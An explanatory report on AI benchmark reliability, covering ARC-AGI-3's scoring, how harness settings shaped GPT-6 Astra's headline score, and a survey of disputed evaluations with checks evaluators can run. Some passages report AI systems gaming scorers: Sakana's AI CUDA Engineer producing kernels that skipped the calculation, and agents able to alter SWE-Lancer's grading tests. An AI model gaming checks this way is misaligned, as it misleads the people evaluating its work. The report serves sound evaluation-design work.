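The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, launched the benchmark in March 2026 and describes it in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn of a game, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. Each game has several levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for playing them.

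Another 110 games are private. ARC Prize uses 55 of them to test companies' models and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different. ARC Prize never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. About ten people played each game, all for the first time, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. Testers finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the public games.

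### Scoring by the number of moves

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each completed level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed that level (the higher of the two middle values if an even number of players completed it). ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to model actions to penalise systems that find the solution by trying everything. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human figure scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

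Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number in the game. Here is an example with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%. The model completed four of the five levels, but someone who saw only that number might think it had completed a third of the game. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

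A level's score is also capped at 115%, and a game can score no more than the weighted share of levels completed. A model that misses only the last of five levels can therefore score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, on that game. (The technical report's formula applies the level cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's text also gives 115%.) Because a fast level can make up for a slow one, a model can score 100% without matching the human figure on every level.

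In April, ARC Prize added the 115% allowance and made the human standard easier to meet. At launch, it had compared models with the second-best player on each level. But on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that player's number of actions impossible to match. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### The first scores

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at launch, with 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. The Decoder wrote in its headline that every frontier model had scored below 1%, but the article warned that the benchmark measures people and machines on different scales. ARC Prize set these scores beside "100%" for humans. The 100% meant that at least one person had solved each game, while the models' scores also depended on how many moves they used.

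The models mostly failed to win the games, rather than winning them slowly and losing points to the squared penalty. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a completed level always scores at least 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in total, so it completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

A model that reaches the limit on actions in one level never gets to the later levels, so the limit can lower its score a lot. According to the technical report, the effect on scores is negligible, which is true for the level where the model runs out of actions, since that level would have earned less than 4% anyway. But if a model took six times as many actions as people to learn the controls on the first of five levels, and matched them on the rest, it would score 94% without the limit and zero with it.

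### Why ARC Prize used one minimal interface

ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. Any software that controls what input a model gets on each turn is a harness, so this setup used one, although ARC Prize described it as not using a harness.

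ARC Prize gave every model the same plain interface to make comparison easier and to measure the models' intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who design harnesses. It argued that a future general intelligence would not need "task-specific external handholding".

An experiment with a harness from Duke University supported the second reason. The researchers developed it using three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. So a high score in a specially built harness may be a poor predictor of how a model will do on the next game.

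*ARC-AGI-3* also takes the 97.1% as clear evidence that the format in which models received the game was not holding them back. But the Duke harness, unlike the official interface, let the model search its record of earlier moves with code. The result therefore suggests that models struggled partly because they couldn't make good use of what had already happened.

### What the official harness discarded

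OpenAI investigated this problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's private games. Its researchers Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report their findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

After every action, the official harness deleted the private reasoning Sol had written before replying. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

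The harness also cut the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 4,096 cells, and each cell takes at least one character, so at most about 42 screens fit. One level of the public game vc33 takes around 50 actions, so the harness could cut the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning and swapped the cut-off for compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

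OpenAI ran this test itself, on the easier public games, and didn't report how much each setting contributed. But it used the same model both times and added no advice about the games, so Sol must have been capable of more than it showed with the official harness.

The finding also undermines ARC Prize's claim in April that humans and AI received identical information and that neither had an advantage. Both saw the same games and prompt, but the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, while Sol's reasoning disappeared after every move.

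OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The average is far below 100% because many testers gave up or ran out of time, and the human standard for each level comes only from those who completed it. By this estimate, Sol scored below the average tester even with the better settings.

### Astra in two harnesses

By the time OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize had tested it in two setups on the private games it uses for companies' models. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, built on OpenAI's developer interface, preserves private reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. The figure with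 effort set to none comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
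| None | – | 96.7% | – | – |

Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and very little in the adapter. This may be because a model that loses its reasoning has to redo it on each turn, so it benefits from a larger allowance. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions and therefore fewer model calls.

With effort set to none, Astra's score in the adapter was still 34 points above its best Standard score. If that setting turns private reasoning off completely, the adapter had none to preserve. The advantage would then have to come from the adapter's better record of the game, or from thoughts Astra wrote in its ordinary replies. OpenAI's July explanation had put more emphasis on the lost reasoning. Changing each setting separately would show which matters more.

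Training on similar puzzles could have raised both scores, but it would not explain the gap between them, because both came from runs of the same model. ARC Prize believes such training did raise scores on the two earlier versions of its benchmark, whether or not companies intended it.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was outperforming people who had done fairly well. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers less than $20 for each game they tried.

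### 99.9% beside 7.8%

OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table listed this figure beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but the post does not give Astra's other score, 62.7%.

OpenAI had good reason to know that the comparison was unfair to Sol, because five weeks earlier it had shown that the same two settings tripled Sol's score on the public games. On launch day, a reader called intenex pointed this out in kibae's Hacker News thread, *GPT-6 Astra*, and quoted an estimate from OpenAI's post that Sol would score roughly 30% in the newer harness. A later version of the post does not contain that estimate.

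With the estimate, we can compare the models in either harness:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI's harness | about 30% (estimate) | 99.9% |

OpenAI's table compared the top left figure with the bottom right one, a difference of 92 points. Changing only the model raises the score by 55 points in the Standard harness, or by about 70 in OpenAI's. The harness therefore accounts for between about 22 and 37 of the 92 points, and the new model for the rest.

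The choice of effort setting also raised the score slightly. The published 99.9% came from high effort, and OpenAI notes that it reports the best score at any effort setting. The Next Web reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's score at maximum effort. A model is unlikely to get worse at these games by reasoning more, so the extra 1.3 points may well be luck.

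### How the press reported it

The Next Web admitted that its launch article had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. Its follow-up, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, then reported that Astra had "reached human parity" on the benchmark. That phrase probably came from ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who said in a quote for OpenAI's launch post that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His quote doesn't mention the harness either, so ARC Prize shares some responsibility for the omission.

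The Next Web published its correction three days after the launch and explained the two setups clearly. But its new headline overcorrected by attributing the number to a harness and "not the model". OpenAI estimated that Sol would have scored about 30% in the same harness, so most of the improvement came from the model.

Other writers reported both scores from the start. Buntz (2026) put the lower figure first in a same-day article for R&D World, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted the same day that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Astra's closest competitor, had no published result. Any reporter who looked at ARC Prize's page as well as OpenAI's could therefore have found this information.

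TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* compared Astra's 99.9% with "an average human tester's 48%". The 48% is OpenAI's estimate for the public games, but Astra played the harder private ones. People would probably score lower on those, so the comparison understates Astra's lead. Even Astra's lower score of 62.7% is above 48%.

### Claims about general intelligence

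At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in his opinion OpenAI had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. TechRepublic cited the 99.9% score as partial support for his confidence. The Next Web later wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of" that score, which makes his personal opinion sound like a conclusion the company drew from one test.

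ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. ARC Prize was less cautious in April, when it began its account of the human tests by writing that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human". It added, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

ARC Prize can consistently treat a low score as evidence against AGI and a high score as insufficient evidence for it. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails to learn simple games does not meet that definition, but one that learns them may still fail to learn other things. But ARC Prize wrote as if the gap on one benchmark could settle whether a system is AGI, which made it easier for others to treat a closed gap as proof that it is.

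OpenAI's own definition of AGI is different again. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3...* (2026) points out that the company's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. No score on puzzle games can establish that. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, which would have been more relevant because it tests work tasks from 44 occupations.

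### The December results

ARC Prize released new results on 4 December, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported for the technology site Paktechstan:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best Standard score had risen from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than nine months. Companies' improved harnesses cannot explain that rise, because all the Standard scores come from ARC Prize's interface. The verdict that AI could barely play these games was fair in March for models in the official harness, but it was out of date by autumn.

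The organisers also awarded first place for papers to Alexis Fox and colleagues, whose system records everything a model sees and does and lets the model search that record with code. Fox had worked on the Duke harness, so the idea behind the 97.1% score in March was still successful at the end of the year.

### Which score belongs to the model?

The argument for the Standard harness is that if every company's model gets the same interface, differences in their scores should come from the models. This works well for tracking progress over time, and it also separates the leading models, which the adapters no longer do. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are only 2.5 points apart in their adapters, but 20.5 points apart in the Standard harness.

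But a common interface isolates the model's effect on the score only if it handicaps every model about equally, and the Standard harness doesn't seem to. Switching to it from an adapter lowers Astra's score by 30 points and Argon's by 48. Argon can evidently learn nearly all the games when it keeps a good record of them, so its low Standard score mostly reflects how badly it plays without one.

A Standard score is a poor basis for saying how far a model is from human learning, because it also depends on an additional skill that the human players did not need, which is coping with the loss of their thoughts after each move. ARC Prize could reply that coping with this is part of intelligence. A person who knew they would forget their thoughts would write good notes, and the prompt does tell models that only their reply carries over. That makes the skill reasonable to test, but it doesn't make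 the score a fair comparison with people who could remember their thoughts.

The line between the model and the harness also depends on how a company builds its service. ARC Prize counts whatever happens behind a developer's interface as part of the model, including tools it cannot see. If OpenAI's servers had kept private reasoning automatically instead of through a setting, some of the adapter's advantage might have counted towards Astra's Standard score.

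OpenAI argues for using the developer's setup because it shows what users get. The evidence mostly supports this. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, and any outside developer can turn them on. ARC Prize itself ran the adapter on private games, and the runs that scored better also cost less. But developers who still use OpenAI's older interface, or who discard the reasoning as ARC Prize did, may get results closer to the Standard ones.

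The larger risk is that "what users get" could come to mean the best harness anyone can build for the test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present the harness called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. Together with the earlier results, this gives GPT-5.6 Sol three very different scores on the same 25 public games:

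| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema's score is impressive evidence of what Sol can do with help, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user would get. When the model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Like the retries in the MIT exam study, these reruns were chosen using the test's own score. OpenAI's two settings involve no such selection and apply to any long task. That is a sound reason to accept its adapter as part of the product while treating Schema as a separate system.

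The adapter score is therefore better for comparing Astra with people, who also remember what they have tried. It is also better evidence of what Astra can learn, because if Astra fails a game only when the harness deletes its reasoning, the game is within its ability. The Standard score is more useful for comparing a model with its predecessors. Comparing companies is harder, because the shared harness handicaps their models unequally and their adapters differ. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness, but Faisal gives no adapter score for it, so the December results don't show whether it learns the games better than Astra when both can remember what they have tried.

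## What the cases share, where they differ and how common such faults are

The table compares ten disputed results from 2022 to 2026. In one of them, Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer searched for high scores and found a weakness in the scorer.

| Case | Fault | Effect | Who made the claim | Who found the fault | First public objection | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's puzzle study | Output limit, impossible crossings, all-or-nothing scoring | Models looked too weak | Apple researchers | Outsiders online | 1 day | Models slipped on long procedures and failed some short crossings |
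| GPT-4's "decline" | Only primes in the test, formatting that broke code | Newer version looked too weak | Stanford and Berkeley researchers | Two Princeton computer scientists | Within days | GPT-4's behaviour had changed |
| GPT-4's perfect MIT score | Leaked answers, retries, self-grading | Too strong | A team that included MIT professors | Three MIT students | 2 days | GPT-4 probably got most questions right |
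| Emergent abilities | All-or-nothing metrics | Progress looked too sudden | Google-led team | Stanford researchers | About 10 months | Some jumps remain under smoother metrics |
| GPT-4's bar exam percentile | Comparison with mostly repeat takers | Too strong | OpenAI | A doctoral student at MIT | 2 months | GPT-4 passed |
| Hallucination rates | Readers assumed the wrong denominator | Usually too weak | News sites and blogs | – | – | Many models guess when they don't know |
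| SWE-bench Verified | Tests that reject sound patches and accept bad ones | Both | AI companies | Outside researchers, then OpenAI | Within a year | Average scores may be roughly right |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Broken tests, answers within reach | Both | Scale AI and OpenAI | A LessWrong writer, Datacurve, OpenAI | 1 day after OpenAI recommended it | The best models solve nearly all the repaired tasks |
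| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Comparison across different harnesses | Gain looked too large | OpenAI | A Hacker News reader | Same day | Astra is far ahead of its predecessor |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Scorer that accepted invalid code | Too strong | Sakana AI | Users of X | Within a week | Some of the code was sound |

OpenAI's bar exam percentile and ARC-AGI-3 comparison, and Sakana's speedups, all exaggerated what the companies' own systems had done. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, though, and academics produced the perfect MIT score, which exaggerated GPT-4's performance just as much.

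Outsiders found some faults without seeing a model's outputs. They could prove from the rules in Apple's paper that some crossings were impossible, and Martínez checked the bar exam percentile against public charts. But critics needed the researchers' data to discover that one test used only prime numbers and that the MIT answers had leaked. Outputs also help show how much of a result a fault explains. Apple's record of where models made their first wrong moves did this for the output limit.

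Several rebuttals also overreached, including Lawsen's comment on Apple's study, the MIT professors' statement about GPT-4 and the Stanford news item on emergent abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, who ran the missing test, and Martínez, who recalculated the percentile, were more careful and limited their conclusions to what they found.

### Fast code that skipped the work

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to write kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation on an Nvidia chip. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

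Users of X soon found that some of the kernels were not doing the required calculations. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, according to a TechCrunch story reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. The newsletter Import AI (2025) explained that the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used, left correct answers in the chip's memory, so a kernel could pick up an answer without calculating it.

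A false pass does more damage when the system is searching for the fastest code, because code that skips the work is usually the fastest. Suppose one candidate kernel in 100 passes without doing its job. Among 100 independent candidates, there is a 63% chance of at least one such kernel (1 − 0.99^100), and a search that keeps the fastest will probably choose it. In the MIT study, GPT-4's retries also gave the grader more chances to make a mistake, but a wrong answer that passed scored no higher than a right one.

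Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes in its evaluation, and promised to revise its paper. Zhu and colleagues later found another weakness in KernelBench, which varied the numbers it fed to each kernel but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. A kernel could therefore pass the test but fail on other inputs. When the researchers re-examined Sakana's kernels, they found that the test had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

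### Famous cases and the missing denominator

Cases chosen because they became famous cannot show how often evaluations mislead. Surprising results attract attention, and an artifact is one way to get a surprising result. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 evaluations have a serious artifact, and that 20% of those make headlines, compared with 1% of the 950 sound ones. About ten faulty and ten sound evaluations would become famous, so about half of the famous results would be wrong even though only 5% of all evaluations were faulty. The true rate could also be higher than the famous cases suggest, because few people check obscure results.

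Systematic reviews avoid part of this problem. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered the same questions about each one.

Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. About 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators said it did, and 32% included a comparison with people. In 41%, exact matching was the only metric.

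These figures show how often safeguards are missing, not how often scores are wrong. A benchmark may rank models correctly without a statistical test, and bad questions may still appear in one that has every safeguard. Some of the answers also depended on judgement. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

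Eriksson and colleagues gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly criticise AI benchmarks. They started from well-cited critical papers, followed the citations in both directions, and sorted the complaints into nine groups. More than half of the publications dated from 2023 or later. The review is good evidence that researchers in many fields, from cybersecurity to sociology, have found problems with benchmarks. It can't show how common faults are, because a benchmark that worked well would rarely have prompted a critical paper.

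### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues listed 17 benchmarks for AI agents that leading companies used or that had won conference awards, and audited ten of them for faults using a checklist. Seven had faulty tasks, such as ones that agents could solve by a shortcut or could not complete at all. Seven had faults in their scoring. All ten had gaps in how results were reported, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

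Some faults were very large. On the airline tasks of TauBench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks included requests an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the scorer checked only that the booking was unchanged. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, let agents alter the tests used to grade their work, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything.

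However, these two figures show what an agent could score by exploiting the scorer, not how much any published score was inflated. No result in the audit shows that a leading model cheated to reach 100% on SWE-Lancer. The 31-point error in Sakana's kernels is stronger evidence because it comes from work that a real system produced.

Faults also made agents look worse, and a benchmark that was sound at launch can develop faults even if nobody edits it. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. By the time of the audit, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

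The ten benchmarks were not a random sample, so "seven in ten" is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. But companies quote popular benchmarks most often, so faults in those are the most likely to end up in a public verdict.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions. Its creators accepted a question only if leading models failed it, so the low scores at launch were "partially by design" (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). This filter also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions remain if no model gives the wrong reference answer, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

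In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, directly conflicted with published research, as quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was "oganesson". FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify an answer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

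The exam's organisers did their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as faulty, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object. An expert can also be wrong to object. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions.

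The largest repair came from Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scoring, so the 73% of questions revised or marked uncertain did not all have wrong answers.

We can use the scores to estimate the share of text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those questions and 9.95 points across all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of all text-only questions (9.95/38.0). The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models in the team's results. The true share of faulty questions could be higher, because some of the uncertain ones may also be wrong.

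The repaired questions were easier than the rest. By the same estimate, xAI's Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right but about 24% of the others. The original filter could explain this, since an easy question would have passed it only if its reference answer was wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers when checking and revising questions, which may have moved some reference answers towards the answers models tend to give.

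### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that benchmarks can be useful even when their scores are wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes these tests are fundamentally broken but fixable. In an essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he points out that models' accuracy often changes from one dataset to another while their ranking stays the same.

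The best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy pictures from the web that matched the standard benchmark, ImageNet, in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The formula applied earlier to SWE-Bench Pro also shows when a ranking should survive. With b as the share of faulty questions, and a and g as the pass rates on sound and faulty ones, the gap between the scores of models A and B is

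gap = (1 − b)(a_A − a_B) + b(g_A − g_B)

If two models do equally well on the faulty questions, the gap between their overall scores shrinks, but the model that does better on the sound questions stays ahead. It can fall behind if it does worse on the faulty ones. For example, if 26% of the questions are faulty, a one-point lead on the sound questions adds 0.74 points to its overall margin, but a three-point deficit on the faulty ones subtracts 0.78, which is enough to reverse the order.

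The repair of Humanity's Last Exam provides a test:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
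| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained at least 7.8 points on the full set, but no model overtook another, which supports Hardt's argument. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third to first. The overall ranking did not change because the other questions outweighed those shifts.

Close rankings are much less reliable. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks, using only questions that did not seem to favour one developer's family of models over another's. The overall rankings barely changed (correlations of 0.90 to 0.95). But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one point of each other swapped places. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more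 than with comparable questions chosen at random. Coding leaderboards have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues cite work that found 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified were wrong because the tests had accepted bad patches.

Hardt himself doubts that the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language models. Developers train them on huge collections of web text, so one model may have seen far more material like the test than another. He compares the better-prepared model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam, and suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this practice that needs no separate training data. Two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models quite differently before the practice, but the rankings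 agreed much better afterwards.

The wording of questions can also change how models rank. *Position* (2025) rephrased benchmark questions in natural ways for seven small open models. On one task, two smaller models beat larger ones from the same families on the original questions but lost to them on the rephrased ones. Hardt adds that benchmarks combining many tasks into one ranking behave like voting systems, in which adding a weak candidate can change the order of the leaders.

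By Hardt's argument, then, flawed evaluations can still support claims that one model is clearly better than another under the same conditions. For example, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the bar exam whichever group of people we compare them with, and Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin in ARC Prize's Standard harness.

It does not support "AI cannot reason" or "GPT-4 can earn an MIT degree", which depend on how well a model did, not on which model did better. Comparisons with people can also be wrong, since a fault may affect only one side, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness did. Even a ranking of two versions of one model can be wrong if the fault affects something only one of them does, such as the June GPT-4 putting formatting marks around its code.

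## What to check before releasing a score and what to publish with it

A flawed test can still rank models correctly, but a claim about what a model can do depends on the score itself. Simple checks before publication would have exposed most of the faults in these disputed results, and some of those checks take almost no effort.

### Before the main run

Evaluators should first prove that every task has a solution. For a puzzle, they can write a program that solves it (an "oracle solver" in Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist). Such a program would have failed on Apple's six-pair river crossings. For an exam question, someone who hasn't seen the reference answer should solve it using only what the model will receive. This check would have exposed the unanswerable MIT questions.

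A passing reference solution doesn't show that the scorer will accept other correct answers. Every task in SWE-bench Verified came with a human fix that passed the tests, yet many tests rejected patches that fixed the same problem differently. A second solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would reveal some of these faults.

The next step is to run an agent that does nothing. Its score is the baseline, and a high baseline means that the scorer rewards something other than doing the task. On TauBench's airline tasks, such an agent scored 38%. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is a program that always gives the same answer. One that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% on the 2023 test that contained only prime numbers. Other crude agents can reveal different flaws. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass some TauBench tasks by printing the entire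 database, because the scorer only checked whether the right text appeared somewhere in the reply.

A short trial with real models can reveal subtler faults. If models fail tasks that look easy, the tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can hack websites, agents kept succeeding at one attack because they could contact a forbidden server themselves instead of making the website do it. CVE-Bench also counted a different attack as successful whenever the command SLEEP appeared in a database's log, even if the database had not executed it. That fault alone inflated success rates by 32.5 points.

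### After the run

Evaluators should count the answers that reached the output limit, then rerun those questions with a larger limit. This would have shown Apple's team that the limit was a problem for its 15-disk towers, and shown the critics that the limit was not why the models failed at eight disks. These reruns don't inflate the score the way retries inflated GPT-4's MIT result, as long as evaluators choose questions because the answers were unfinished, not because they were wrong.

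People should then read a random sample of passes and another of failures. NAAIMES recommends reading transcripts of failed or anomalous runs in particular, but correcting only failures, as Ansari and colleagues did when they repaired PHYBench, can only raise the score. A sample of passes would also have shown how generously GPT-4 graded its own answers to MIT questions. Even if a reviewer checks 50 passes and finds no mistakes, up to about 6% of all passes could still be wrong (at 95% confidence).

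A second metric shows whether a striking result depends on the scoring rule. GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic, for example, became steady progress when answers received partial credit. Bean and colleagues also suggest testing formatting skill separately or letting models retry after a formatting error. Either method would have shown that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 could still write working code.

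### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model passes a share p of n questions, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. A model that scores 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so its interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

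The formula assumes that the questions are independent. A reading test may have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss most of them. On DROP, one such test, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large once he accounted for this grouping. The MIT exam needed the same adjustment because many of its questions were parts of the same exercise.

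To compare models A and B on the same questions, Miller uses

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

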